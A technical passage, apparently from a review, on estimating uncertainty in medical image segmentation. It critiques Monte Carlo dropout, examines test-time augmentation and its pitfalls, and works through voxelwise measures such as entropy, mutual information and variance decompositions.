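The Kullback–Leibler divergence that variational inference minimises is defined only if q gives zero probability to everything that the posterior gives zero probability. Dropout breaks this condition because its q puts probability on isolated points, while a smooth posterior gives each single setting of the weights zero probability. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, conclude that the usual objective is undefined, so "closest to the posterior" has no meaning as it stands.

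They also repair much of the damage. As an alternative to the narrow bell curves of the original derivation, Gal had later proposed rounding both distributions to a fine grid. Hron and colleagues prove that both routes lead to the same limit once one subtracts a constant that grows without bound:

E_q[log q(ω) − log p(ω)]

They call this the quasi-KL divergence. It gives the same gradients as the objective that Gal and Ghahramani used, so nobody has to train differently. But it is not a true divergence, since its minimum need not be zero, and the resulting objective no longer gives a lower bound on the probability of the data under the model. Using it to choose the prior may therefore favour priors that suit dropout over priors that suit the data. The repair makes the training objective legitimate and leaves open whether its solution resembles the posterior. (The same paper's harsher finding,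 that the posterior may not exist at all, applies to a variant called Gaussian dropout with a particular prior, and not to the on-or-off kind.)

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that dropout's posterior poorly resembles the exact one. Their benchmark is a curve built from ten fixed bumps. The network's weights are the bump heights, and the true heights are drawn at random. Dropout can only keep or remove each bump, so its posterior consists of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible curves. None of these is the true curve, so dropout gives the true curve probability zero, and the divergence from the exact posterior to dropout's is infinite. Gaussian approximations gave divergences between 0.8 and 4.2.

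The zero is weak evidence against dropout, because any finite collection of curves would fail this test, including a deep ensemble or a thousand samples from the exact posterior. A collection can fail even when its curves closely surround the truth. The stronger objection concerns where the 1,024 curves lie. Training chooses a single set of heights, and all the other curves come from setting some of those heights to zero. The one-weight model likewise has one point at w* and the other at 0, however well the data support the values in between. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest reading dropout as a different model, in which each weight has a random on-off switch. Training fits the weights but leaves the switches at their prior probabilities, so the variation between passes comes from the part of the model that the data never updated.

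### Between and beyond the training data

*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) compared dropout with a Gaussian process and a small Bayesian neural network. A Gaussian process puts a probability distribution on whole functions and has an exact posterior when the noise is Gaussian. The Bayesian network's weights were sampled from the posterior by a slow but much more accurate method than dropout. Each model learned a wavy one-dimensional curve from 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, with no training points between −0.5 and 0.5. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15.

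The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network gave narrow intervals near the training points and wider ones in the gap in the training data and beyond its ends. The dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. More noise in the training data widened them by about the same amount inside and outside the gap.

A two-dimensional version omitted training data from a circular region that contained ripples. Dropout's predictions were badly wrong in that region, but its variance was no higher there than elsewhere, while the Gaussian process had high variance there. The dropout network needed 10,000 training points to fit the data about as well as the Gaussian process did with 500, so a smaller training set does not explain dropout's flat variance.

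Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts recovered much of the missing shape of the uncertainty, because the networks' predictions differed most where there was no training data. When Djupskås and colleagues left out dropout, the shape was even closer to the Bayesian one, which suggests that the improvement came from training the networks separately. Separately trained networks without dropout form a deep ensemble, which takes more computation to train than a single network.

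This comparison has weaknesses. The dropout rate and weight penalty stayed the same for every dataset size, contrary to the derivation, and the Bayesian network used a different activation function. Djupskås and colleagues want more experiments before anyone rejects the method outright. Foong and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because they compared dropout with near-exact inference in the same kind of network, and they can explain part of the failure.

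Take a network with one hidden layer that does not drop its inputs. Its output is a weighted sum of hidden units, and dropout varies the weights w_i independently, so

Var(f(x)) = Σ_i Var(w_i)·h_i(x)² + constant

Each h_i is the output of a rectified linear unit, which is zero on one side of a boundary and rises linearly on the other. Its square is flat and then curves upwards, so a sum of these squares is convex. The variance between two training clusters therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at the clusters, whatever the weights or dropout rate. Near-exact inference in the same network did give a higher variance between the clusters than at either one.

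The theorem does not apply to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues prove that dropout with two hidden layers can represent essentially any pattern of variance. In their experiments, however, training did not find the right pattern. Dropout's standard deviation between the clusters was often around ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. These problems have only a few input variables, so "between the data" has a clearer meaning than it does for scans with millions of voxels. The results are still a reason not to assume that a dropout map will show high uncertainty on an unfamiliar lesion.

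### Ranking errors without a posterior

Dropout spread can be higher on wrong voxels than on correct ones, and so help find errors, even if it does not approximate a posterior or correctly measure what the network does not know. This is because predictions that change when a few features are missing may well be wrong more often. In Hauke and colleagues' chest X-ray study, ranking predictions by how close their probability was to 0.5 gave an error-detection AUROC of 0.74, and adding the dropout spread raised it to 0.77, a modest but statistically clear gain.

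This reply is the most convincing one, but it covers only the kinds of error on which the ranking has been tested. Foong and colleagues tried a task in which the spread has to show where the network lacks knowledge. They started with five labelled examples of naval engine data and 50 times added the label of the example with the highest spread. With one hidden layer, the network's final error was 0.69, against 0.22 when examples were picked at random. With two to four layers, the two strategies gave similar errors, whereas exact inference cut the error by about two thirds. The dropout network kept returning to clusters it had already sampled heavily, because its spread there did not shrink.

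## How test-time augmentation produces repeated predictions

Test-time augmentation varies the scan while keeping the network fixed. It works with any trained network, including one without dropout layers, and does not rely on a posterior over weights. *Uncertainty-aware automated labeling of intracranial arteries using deep learning* compares several architectures and uses test-time augmentation because it does not depend on dropout layers, whereas the results of Monte Carlo dropout vary with the dropout rate and the position of those layers. However, the results of test-time augmentation depend on the choice of transformations, because the passes can only measure sensitivity to the changes those transformations make.

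### The procedure

1. Choose a transformation, either at random (say, a rotation by 37 degrees) or from a fixed list.
2. Apply it to the scan.
3. Run the trained network on the altered scan in ordinary test mode, with dropout off.
4. Apply the inverse transformation to the probability map, so that every value returns to the voxel it describes.
5. Repeat until there are T maps, then combine them into a segmentation and measure how much they vary.

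If f is the network, X the scan and T_β a transformation with settings β, such as an angle, then one pass gives

p_t = T_β⁻¹(f(T_β(X)))

(T without a subscript is still the number of passes.) If a slice is 100 voxels wide and the transform is a left-right flip, tissue at position 30 moves to position 71. The network predicts a probability for it there, and step 4 moves that probability back to position 30. Without step 4, the probabilities at position 30 would be for different tissue in different passes.

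A network is equivariant to flips if flipping the scan only flips the output. All passes would then agree after step 4. A U-Net generally is not equivariant to flips, because its filters have an orientation. A filter that responds to tissue brightening from left to right responds differently when the tissue brightens from right to left. For a change of brightness or contrast, the network should ideally be invariant, meaning that its output stays the same, and step 4 is unnecessary. *SegMatch*, a method for segmenting surgical instruments from partly labelled data, relies on the same distinction.

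Each test-time augmentation pass takes about as long as a Monte Carlo dropout pass, plus the time to transform the image. But the early layers have to run on every pass because the input changes each time.

### The scan as one of many possible scans

People first averaged predictions over altered copies of an image to improve accuracy. Ayhan and Berens (2018) used the variation between those predictions as an uncertainty estimate. The review *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* describes how they cropped, resized and recoloured photographs of the retina in 128 ways, ran a network that detects diabetic eye disease, and took the interquartile range of its predictions. They didn't need to map the predictions back to positions in the original image because each one was a label for the whole image.

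Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, brought the idea to segmentation and gave it a probabilistic form. They treat the scan X as one of many that the scanner could have produced of the same anatomy:

X = T_β(X_0) + e

X_0 is an underlying image that nobody observes, T_β moves, turns or resizes it, and e is noise. Neither β nor e is known, so each has a prior distribution, p(β) and p(e). If both were known, one could recover X_0, segment it, and move the result into the position of the observed scan. Instead, each pass draws values at random and does the same:

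y_t = T_βt(f(T_βt⁻¹(X − e_t))), with β_t ~ p(β) and e_t ~ p(e)

The expected output is an integral over both priors, and the average of the T passes is its Monte Carlo estimate:

E(Y | X) = ∫∫ T_β(f(T_β⁻¹(X − e))) p(β) p(e) dβ de ≈ (1/T) Σ_t y_t

Here the inverse transformation acts on the image and the forward one on the output, the reverse of the procedure above. This makes no difference for flips and full-circle rotations, because the inverses have the same distribution as the originals. It matters slightly for scaling: if the factors are drawn between 0.8 and 1.2, the network receives the scan at 0.83 to 1.25 times its original size.

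Wang and colleagues tested the method on two-dimensional MRI slices of fetal brains, with these priors:

| Setting | Distribution |
|---|---|
| Flip along each axis | Probability 0.5 |
| Rotation | Any angle, all equally likely |
| Scaling | Uniform between 0.8 and 1.2 |
| Noise | Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 0.05 |

A fetus can lie at any angle to the scanner, so the rotation prior describes real variation. The prior for three-dimensional scans of brain tumours used the same ranges and allowed any rotation about each axis. Adults do not lie upside down in the scanner, so this prior is hard to defend as a description of how those scans arise.

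Wang and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise prior to 0.05 because smoothing a normalised image lowered its standard deviation from 1 to about 0.95. But the variances of independent components add, so if the smoothing removed only independent noise, that noise would have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.31. The filter also removes fine anatomy, so 0.31 is too high, though the true figure could still be well above 0.05. Subtracting a random e_t makes the scan noisier, because the new draw is unrelated to the noise already in X. If both have a standard deviation of 0.05, the total rises to about 0.07. Recovering X_0 would require values of e that are likely given the observed scan, rather than draws from the prior. In practice, the noise passes test how the network responds to slightly noisier scans, which is a reasonable test but a more modest one than the equations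 imply.

Accuracy stopped improving at about 20 passes for the fetal brains and 40 for the tumours. Wang and colleagues advise finding this point on validation data for each new task, since objects that vary more in position may need more passes.

### Kinds of transformation

| Transformation | How the output returns to the original grid | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and right-angle rotations | Exactly, by reordering voxels | Left and right organs change places |
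| Other rotations, scaling, fractional shifts | By interpolation | Blurred edges and missing corners |
| Elastic deformation | By an approximate inverse warp | Slow, with errors in the inversion |
| Noise, contrast, brightness | It never left | Faint structures disappear |

Flips and right-angle rotations are the numerically safest augmentations. Each of the three axes of a three-dimensional scan can be flipped or not, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. Adding right-angle rotations brings the number to 48, but many of these are unsuitable for scans with thick slices. The fetal scans had pixels of 0.63 to 1.58 mm and slices 3 to 6 mm thick, so turning such a stack on its side would give the network a differently shaped grid.

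A square has eight symmetries. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, used six of them on photographs of the retina: the original, two flips and three rotations. He describes these as covering the symmetry group of the square, but they omit the two reflections across its diagonals. *Spatially Selective Self-Training for Unsupervised Building Change Detection* (2026) uses all eight on satellite images because a view from directly overhead has no natural upright orientation. Some medical work uses fewer. For example, *Pseudo-RGB Slice Stacking in 2D ResUNet for High-Sensitivity Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation* averages the predictions for the original and two flips.

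Such a fixed list has no sampling error, since one can run all of it. But a three-dimensional scan has only eight possible flips, so anyone who wants a finer estimate of the spread has to add another kind of transformation.

Elastic deformation, which Ronneberger and colleagues emphasised in training, is harder to use at test time because the prediction must be warped back to match the original image, a step that training does not need. The inverse warp usually has no simple formula, and it does not exist if the original warp folds the image over itself. Wang and colleagues call elastic deformation a straightforward extension of their model, but *Automatic Brain Tumor Segmentation using Convolutional Neural Networks with Test-Time Augmentation* (2018) uses only flips, rotation and scaling as its spatial transformations at test time because more complex deformations take longer.

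Intensity changes avoid the mapping problem. Besides noise and contrast, Wang and colleagues suggest simulating an MRI bias field, a gradual change in brightness across the image caused by the scanner rather than the tissue. Many pipelines normalise each scan by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which exactly cancels any uniform change in brightness or contrast made beforehand. The passes would then agree perfectly for a reason unrelated to the network. *ε-SegFormer* (2026), which segments electron microscope images, applies its intensity changes after normalisation.

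### Uncertainty that comes from interpolation

Rotating a scan by 37 degrees puts most voxels between the points of the new grid, so software has to estimate the value at each grid point from nearby voxels. It has to estimate values again when it maps the output back. Both steps blur sharp edges, and the blur varies between passes.

A network that returns its input unchanged shows the effect, since it is equivariant to every transformation and has no uncertainty. Suppose its input is a row of six voxels, half background and half foreground, shifted by half a voxel. Linear interpolation replaces each value with the average of two neighbouring values. At the right-hand end, one of those values lies outside the row, and the software here sets it to zero.

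| Voxel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass without a shift | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shifted row, before and after the network | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output after shifting back | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the two passes | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

This spread all comes from the resampling. A shift by a whole voxel would have left the edge between voxels 3 and 4 intact. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the closest value, produces no in-between values but can move an edge by a whole voxel. It is the usual choice for label maps, and *ε-SegFormer* uses it for labels and bilinear interpolation for images.

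Resampling blur and segmentation errors both cluster at edges, so an uncertainty map made only of this blur would look plausible and might even find errors fairly well. A simple control is to take the probability map from one ordinary pass, transform it and map it back without running the network again, and measure the spread. Any spread beyond this amount in the real uncertainty map is better evidence about the network.

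Voxel 6 illustrates a separate fault at the border. When a square slice is rotated by 45 degrees on a canvas of the same size, about 17 per cent of it falls outside, and something has to fill the empty corners. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) fills them with black pixels. It also describes an earlier study that padded the images before transforming them, so that nothing was lost. *DG-TTA* excludes the voxels that the inverse transformation introduced at the borders. (In that title, TTA stands for test-time adaptation, which updates the network's weights on the new scan.) Excluding these voxels is the cleaner solution for an uncertainty map, although it leaves fewer valid passes near the corners.

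### Flips and organs that have a side

Flipping an image introduces no interpolation error, but it can still invalidate the comparison between predictions. *TotalSegmentator* (2022) introduced a widely used tool that labels 104 structures in CT scans. Its network was trained without mirrored images because they kept it from properly distinguishing left structures from right ones.

Rassekh (2026), in *Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS*, flipped 180 abdominal CT scans from left to right, segmented them with a segmentation network, flipped the outputs back and compared them with the ordinary outputs. These are the steps of test-time augmentation with two passes. The network found the kidneys in the same place both times, losing less than 2 per cent of their voxels, but it swapped the left and right labels on practically every kidney voxel. If both passes are confident, their mean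 gives each kidney a probability of about 0.5 for "left" and 0.5 for "right". The uncertainty map then shows high uncertainty throughout both kidneys, even though the network outlined them consistently.

Swapping the left and right probabilities after mapping back would solve the problem for the kidneys, but not for unpaired organs. The Dice score between the two passes was 0 for the spleen and between 0.36 and 0.40 for the liver, compared with about 0.90 for the heart and 0.97 for the spinal cord. In Rassekh's example image, the network labeled the liver as spleen and the spleen as liver, evidently relying on position. CADS, another group's model that was also trained without mirroring, gave nearly the same results on 120 of the scans. Rassekh proposes mirroring the training images and swapping their paired labels, but has not tested this.

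About one person in 10,000 has mirrored anatomy. Disagreement between passes on the original and mirrored images shows how the network would segment such a person's scan, but it reveals little about the patient who was scanned.

The same objection applies to any transformation that produces scans unlike those in clinical use. *Uncertainty-aware automated labeling of intracranial arteries using deep learning* uses cautious settings, with rotations of up to 18 degrees, shifts of up to five voxels and seven passes. *A computationally frugal, open-source chest CT foundation model for thoracic disease detection* goes much further, with 50 passes that combine noise, smoothing, contrast changes, flips along every axis, rotations and shifts. The paper notes that some of these may hide subtle features, but their only purpose there is to compare the robustness of several models under the same disturbance.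 Strong transformations are reasonable for that comparison. In a map of where one segmentation may be wrong, however, smoothing a small nodule until it vanished would produce variation that mostly reflected the smoothing.

### The effect of augmentation during training

Training on flipped images pushes a network toward matching predictions for a scan and its mirror image, and the test-time passes measure that agreement. Suppose a network trained with flips gives a voxel probabilities of 0.85 on the original scan and 0.83 on the flipped one, while a network trained without them gives 0.85 and 0.55. The second network's larger spread may mean that the voxel is hard to classify, or only that the network was not trained on flipped scans. A network built to be exactly equivariant to flips would show no spread under them at any voxel, including those it gets wrong.

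Wang and colleagues drew augmentations from the same distributions in training and at test time. The altered scans therefore resemble the training images, and the remaining spread in predictions reflects the sensitivity that training did not remove. This is a sensible default, and it makes the full-circle rotations of adult heads less worrying. However, the spread now depends on how long the network trained on augmented images and how strong the augmentation was, as well as on the scan. Spreads from different networks are comparable only if their training augmentation was similar.

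### Combining the outputs

The simplest way to combine the predictions is to average their probabilities, which gives p̄. *FleXray* (2026) averages the predictions for an unaltered X-ray and 15 random variants of it. Only the predictions for left-right flipped variants need mapping back to the original orientation. Averaging hardly changed the Dice score but substantially reduced the number of structures the model marked that were not there.

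Wang and colleagues instead take the most frequent label across passes, which can give a different result from averaging. If three passes give a voxel foreground probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90, the mean is 0.60, which makes it foreground, but two of the three passes label it background. Averaging gives more weight to confident passes, so a confidently wrong pass can do more harm than it would in a vote. Voting also needs a rule for ties. *Style-invariant Cardiac Image Segmentation with Test-time Augmentation* (2020) combines four passes and labels a pixel as heart if at least two of them do, so ties always favour a larger region.

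Both rules treat all transformations as equally informative. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, questioned this for the classification of everyday photographs. With one network, averaging over flips, crops and zooms improved accuracy overall, but a little over a third of the labels it changed ended up wrong. They therefore learned a weight w_t ≥ 0 for each transformation and combined the activations a_t before the softmax function:

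a = Σ_t w_t · a_t

A more flexible version has a separate weight for each transformation and class, fitted on labelled images that the network did not train on. On flower photographs, this raised one network's accuracy from 90.5 per cent with a plain average to 92.6 per cent. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the differences were small and sometimes favoured the plain average. The weights can also save computation. For one ImageNet network, all but 37 of the 128 candidate transformations had zero weight and could be skipped.

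Applying this to segmentation would need a fixed list of transformations and some spare labelled scans. The weights are chosen to give the best combined prediction, so transformations that often cause errors get low weights. Some of those transformations may be the ones that reveal where the network is fragile, so weights chosen for the mask may not suit the uncertainty map.

### Software

MONAI, an open-source library for deep learning on medical images, has a class for test-time augmentation modelled on the work of Wang and colleagues. The user supplies the network and the transformations. The 2021 code runs the network ten times by default, maps the outputs back to the original image's coordinates, and returns the most frequent label, the mean and the standard deviation at each voxel. At least one transformation must be random, and every random transformation must have an inverse in the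 library. The method itself doesn't need an inverse for added noise, because noise doesn't change the position of anything in the image.

Two outputs of the MONAI version can be misleading. The code truncates outputs to whole numbers before finding the most frequent one, so a probability of 0.9 becomes 0, and the result is meaningful only if the outputs are already labels. The code also returns a "volume variation coefficient". Wang and colleagues define this as the standard deviation of the structure's volume across passes divided by its mean volume, but the MONAI code divides the standard deviation of all the output values by their mean. If a structure fills 10 per cent of the image and every pass gives the identical mask, the original measure is 0, but the code returns √(0.1 × 0.9)/0.1 = 3. Users can instead have the class return the separate passes and compute the coefficient from the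 volume in each.

### Selecting transformations automatically

Several recent systems use transformations chosen by experiment or by an algorithm. *When Online Adaptation Hurts* (2026), on heart segmentation, found that the Dice score rose with up to 28 altered views and fell slightly with 36, which required 28 per cent more computation. Flips and scaling complemented each other. Right-angle rotations improved segmentation of the heart muscle but slightly worsened it for the right ventricle, so the best set of transformations depends on the structure, even within one organ.

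*AutoMiSeg* (2025) uses Bayesian optimisation, an efficient way to search possible settings, to tune transformations that make medical images easier for models trained on ordinary photographs. *Test-Time Optimization for Domain Adaptive Open Vocabulary Segmentation* (2025) ranks altered views of an image using a loss that needs no labels, then selects among them.

These methods aim to improve the segmentation, much as researchers often choose a dropout rate for accuracy. A rule that discards the views the network segments badly could improve the mask but remove the disagreement that an uncertainty map depends on. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) called the effect of different augmentations on uncertainty a major open question, and tuning for accuracy does not answer it. Until there is a better method, repeating an analysis with different subsets of the transformations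 is a useful check, as Maganti and Gowda (2026) did in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*. If removing one flip or rotation moves the uncertain regions, they depend too much on the choice of transformations to guide a reader.

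## How repeated predictions become a voxelwise uncertainty map

Monte Carlo dropout and test-time augmentation both give each voxel T foreground probabilities, p_1 to p_T. An uncertainty map needs one number per voxel, and several formulas can combine the T probabilities into one. Two of these formulas can rank the same pair of voxels in opposite orders, so a map is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

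### Measures for a single voxel

Most of the measures use entropy. With natural logarithms, the entropy of a foreground probability p is

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The binary entropy h(p) is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.693), when p is 0.5. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the mean probability p̄, and expected entropy is the mean of the entropies from each pass. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy. It is never negative because h is concave, so the entropy of the mean probability is at least the mean entropy.

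Wang and colleagues instead convert each pass's prediction for a voxel into a label and compute the entropy of these labels. If v is the fraction of passes that label the voxel as foreground, the vote entropy is h(v).

Suppose voxel A has a probability of 0.55 in every pass, while voxel B has 0.05 in half the passes and 0.95 in the rest.

| Measure | Formula | Voxel A | Voxel B |
|---|---|---|---|
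| Predictive entropy | h(p̄) | 0.688 | 0.693 |
| Expected entropy | (1/T) Σ_t h(p_t) | 0.688 | 0.199 |
| Mutual information | h(p̄) − (1/T) Σ_t h(p_t) | 0 | 0.495 |
| Variance across passes | (1/T) Σ_t (p_t − p̄)² | 0 | 0.2025 |
| Vote entropy | h(v) | 0 | 0.693 |

Predictive entropy depends only on the mean of the passes. It is nearly the same for both voxels, so it cannot distinguish consistently uncertain predictions from confident predictions that disagree. As Maganti and Gowda point out, ranking the voxels of a two-class segmentation by entropy is the same as ranking them by how close the probability is to 0.5. A single ordinary pass already provides such a ranking, and 20 passes improve on it only if their mean is a better probability estimate.

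Expected entropy misses the disagreement between passes at voxel B, where it is fairly low because each pass is confident. Mutual information misses uncertainty that every pass shares. It is zero at voxel A, just as it would be at a voxel with a probability of 0.999 in every pass. The two add up to predictive entropy. Kahl and colleagues describe the usual interpretation of expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, though whether those labels are accurate is a separate question.

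Variance across passes also measures disagreement, but on a different scale. When the spread is small,

mutual information ≈ variance / (2p̄(1 − p̄))

A standard deviation of 0.02 gives a mutual information of about 0.0008 if the mean is 0.5, and about 0.0042 if the mean is 0.05. Mutual information therefore gives more weight than variance does to small differences between predictions at voxels where the mean is close to 0 or 1. This seems to help slightly with detecting errors. With six dropout passes, Maganti and Gowda got a higher error-detection AUROC from mutual information than from variance on all four of their datasets, by 0.007 to 0.032.

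Voting discards how far each probability is from the threshold. If the passes alternate between 0.49 and 0.51, vote entropy is at its maximum of 0.693, although mutual information is only 0.0002. If they alternate between 0.55 and 0.95, vote entropy is 0 and mutual information is 0.119. With 20 passes, vote entropy can also take only 11 values, and the smallest one above zero is 0.199.

Wang and colleagues chose entropy over variance because variance poorly describes a distribution with several peaks. This is a good reason when there are several classes, since the variance of the label numbers would depend on how the classes are numbered. With two classes, the choice doesn't change how voxels are ranked, because h(v) and the variance of the votes, v(1 − v), increase and decrease together. It is usually better to keep the probabilities than to convert them to hard labels. In early experiments,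 Christensen and colleagues found that the conversion either made the uncertainty estimates worse or changed nothing.

Voxels like B are extreme cases. In Christensen and colleagues' comparison, average mutual information was less than a fifth of average expected entropy for every method that sampled different network weights. A map of predictive entropy will then look much like a map of expected entropy, and the disagreement between passes will be hard to see unless it has its own map and colour scale.

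### More than two classes

With C classes, p̄_c is the mean probability of class c, and predictive entropy becomes

−Σ_c p̄_c ln p̄_c

Expected entropy is the average of the same sum computed for each pass, and mutual information is again predictive entropy minus expected entropy. Vote entropy replaces p̄_c with the fraction of passes that chose class c. The maximum entropy is now ln C, which is 1.609 for five classes, so a threshold chosen for a two-class map does not carry over.

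With more than two classes, entropy and the highest class probability can rank voxels differently. Mean probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an entropy of 0.693, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have an entropy of 1.040, although the highest probability is 0.5 in both cases.

Some structures overlap, so a voxel can belong to more than one class. In a brain tumour, for instance, the enhancing part lies inside the tumour core, which lies inside the whole tumour. Wong and colleagues therefore apply the two-class formulas to each region separately, which gives three uncertainty maps per scan.

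The variances of the class probabilities have to be combined into one value per voxel. *Estimating uncertainty in deep learning for reporting confidence to clinicians* (Ghoshal, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) averages the standard deviations of all the class probabilities, so the result depends on how many irrelevant classes there are. The average for voxel B is 0.45 with two classes, but adding three classes that always have zero probability lowers it to 0.18. Adding such classes changes neither the entropy nor the sum of the variances.

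### Splitting the variance

The variance version of the decomposition starts from the label itself. If a voxel is foreground with probability p, its label is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of that label is p(1 − p). Averaging over passes gives

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/T) Σ_t p_t(1 − p_t) + (1/T) Σ_t (p_t − p̄)²

The first term on the right equals p̄ minus the mean of p_t², and the second equals the mean of p_t² minus p̄², so they add up to p̄ − p̄². The left side corresponds to predictive entropy, and the two terms on the right to expected entropy and mutual information, respectively. For voxel B, 0.25 = 0.0475 + 0.2025. For voxel A, the whole 0.2475 comes from the first term.

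The word "variance" can refer to either p̄(1 − p̄) or the spread across passes. For voxel A, the first is 0.2475 and the second is 0. The share of uncertainty attributed to disagreement also depends on whether variance or entropy is decomposed. For voxel B, disagreement accounts for 81 per cent of p̄(1 − p̄) but 71 per cent of the entropy.

### Learning the noise as an extra output

Kendall and Gal took a different route to the first term, by training the network to predict the amount of noise. The idea is simplest for a network that predicts a number, such as the distance to an object. It has two outputs, a prediction ŷ and a noise variance σ², and training minimises

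(y − ŷ)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

The network learns to predict the noise variance σ² without noise labels. If the prediction is off by 2, the loss is 2.00 with σ² = 1, 1.19 with σ² = 4, and 2.32 with σ² = 100. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so the network learns to predict a large variance for inputs on which it usually makes large errors. These inputs then have less influence on the rest of training. With dropout on, the total variance is the variance of the T predictions plus the mean of the T predicted noise variances.

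For segmentation, Kendall and Gal put the noise on the activations, before the softmax function. The network predicts an activation f and a noise level σ for every class at each voxel. Random draws then give

a = f + σε, with ε from a standard bell curve

The softmax function converts each draw to probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's average probability. The draws take little computation because only this last step repeats.

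A two-class voxel with a single activation of 2 has a foreground probability of 0.88 without noise, and the loss is 2.13 if the expert labelled it as background. With noise of σ = 3, the average probability falls to about 0.72 and the loss to 1.27. Predicting noise therefore lowers the average loss at a voxel whose label often doesn't match the image.

But an activation of 0.94 without noise also gives a probability of 0.72, and the loss depends only on the average probability. With one label per voxel, we can't tell which description is right, so the learned σ partly reflects how the network happened to fit the data. Kendall and Gal call these models "peculiar", since an ordinary classifier's output can already represent uncertainty that varies with the input.

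The accuracy gains were small. On street scenes, the mean intersection over union was 67.1 per cent for the ordinary network, 67.4 with the noise output, 67.2 with 50 dropout passes and 67.5 with both. Unlike the dropout passes, the noise output added almost no computation.

Won, Paik and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty quantification using Bayesian neural networks in classification* (usually cited as Kwon and colleagues), avoid the extra output. They compute both parts from the probabilities, and for a two-class voxel their formula is the variance identity above. With more classes, each term becomes a table of variances and covariances:

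(1/T) Σ_t [diag(p_t) − p_t p_tᵀ] + (1/T) Σ_t (p_t − p̄)(p_t − p̄)ᵀ

p_t is the vector of class probabilities in pass t, and diag(p_t) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A negative covariance between liver and spleen in the second term would mean that probability shifts between the two labels from pass to pass, which cannot be seen from a single entropy value.

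Ghoshal and colleagues prefer this kind of approach because Kendall and Gal's noise describes the activations rather than the probabilities people use, and because the additional output often makes training unstable. The simpler formula is the natural choice for an existing segmentation network because it requires no retraining.

Published uncertainty maps are not always labelled in the usual way. *Enhanced Uncertainty Estimation in Ultrasound Image Segmentation with MSU-Net* (2024) trains a network to output activations and their variances, then averages the variances over dropout passes and calls the result epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal use that average as the aleatoric part, so the formula is a more reliable guide than the label to what a map shows.

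### Combining dropout and augmentation

Wang and colleagues varied the network and the image together by drawing a new dropout mask and a new transformation for each pass, with the same total number of passes as for either method alone. The resulting map looked similar to the one from augmentation alone, which suggests that the transformations caused most of the disagreement. However, passes that vary both at once cannot be used to measure how much each source contributed.

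If every pass uses a different dropout mask and a different transformation, the predictions cannot show which of the two caused a voxel's value to change. Suppose one pass runs the original image with mask 1 and gives a voxel 0.9, and another runs the flipped image with mask 2 and gives it 0.1. The masks alone could explain the difference, if mask 1 gives 0.9 and mask 2 gives 0.1 whichever way the image faces. The flip alone could also explain it, if the original image gives 0.9 and the flipped image gives 0.1 with either mask. More passes of this kind do not help, because the mask and the image always change together.

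The solution is to cross them, running each of S masks on each of K transformed images. Let p_sk be the probability from mask s and transformation k after mapping back, m_s the mean for mask s over all transformations, and g_k the mean for transformation k over all masks. The variance then splits exactly into three parts:

(1/SK) Σ_s Σ_k (p_sk − p̄)² = (1/S) Σ_s (m_s − p̄)² + (1/K) Σ_k (g_k − p̄)² + (1/SK) Σ_s Σ_k (p_sk − m_s − g_k + p̄)²

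The first part is due to masks, the second to transformations and the third to their interaction. Here is a grid with the same two values on its diagonal:

| | Original | Flipped | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Mask 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The total variance is 0.09, of which masks contribute 0.04, transformations 0.04 and the interaction 0.01. The interaction arises because flipping lowers the probability by 0.2 with mask 1 but by 0.6 with mask 2. Adding the total variance to the mean of p(1 − p) over the four passes, which is 0.15, gives 0.24. This equals p̄(1 − p̄), so the earlier identity still holds.

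Entropy can also isolate one source of uncertainty, but the order of averaging matters. Christensen and colleagues combined dropout with networks that generate several plausible segmentations, and averaged up to ten outputs from each sampled network before computing entropies. They left test-time augmentation for future work. Doing the same with the grid means averaging over the transformations first, which gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 for the two dropout masks and a mutual information of 0.086. Treating all four passes as separate gives 0.205, which mixes the effects of the dropout masks and the transformations.

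A crossed design requires applying the same dropout masks to every transformed image, usually by resetting the random seed before each one. This works best when dropout removes whole channels. If dropout removes single units, the same mask falls on different tissue once the image is flipped, so "the same mask" no longer has a clear meaning.

Combining five dropout masks with eight flips takes 40 forward passes, but splitting the variance into mask, transformation and interaction parts requires only 14 stored maps, with one running sum for each mask, one for each flip, and one sum of squares. With only five masks, the split is a rough estimate of the result over all possible masks, because some of the interaction variance is counted in the other two parts. Standard analysis-of-variance formulas can correct this on average.

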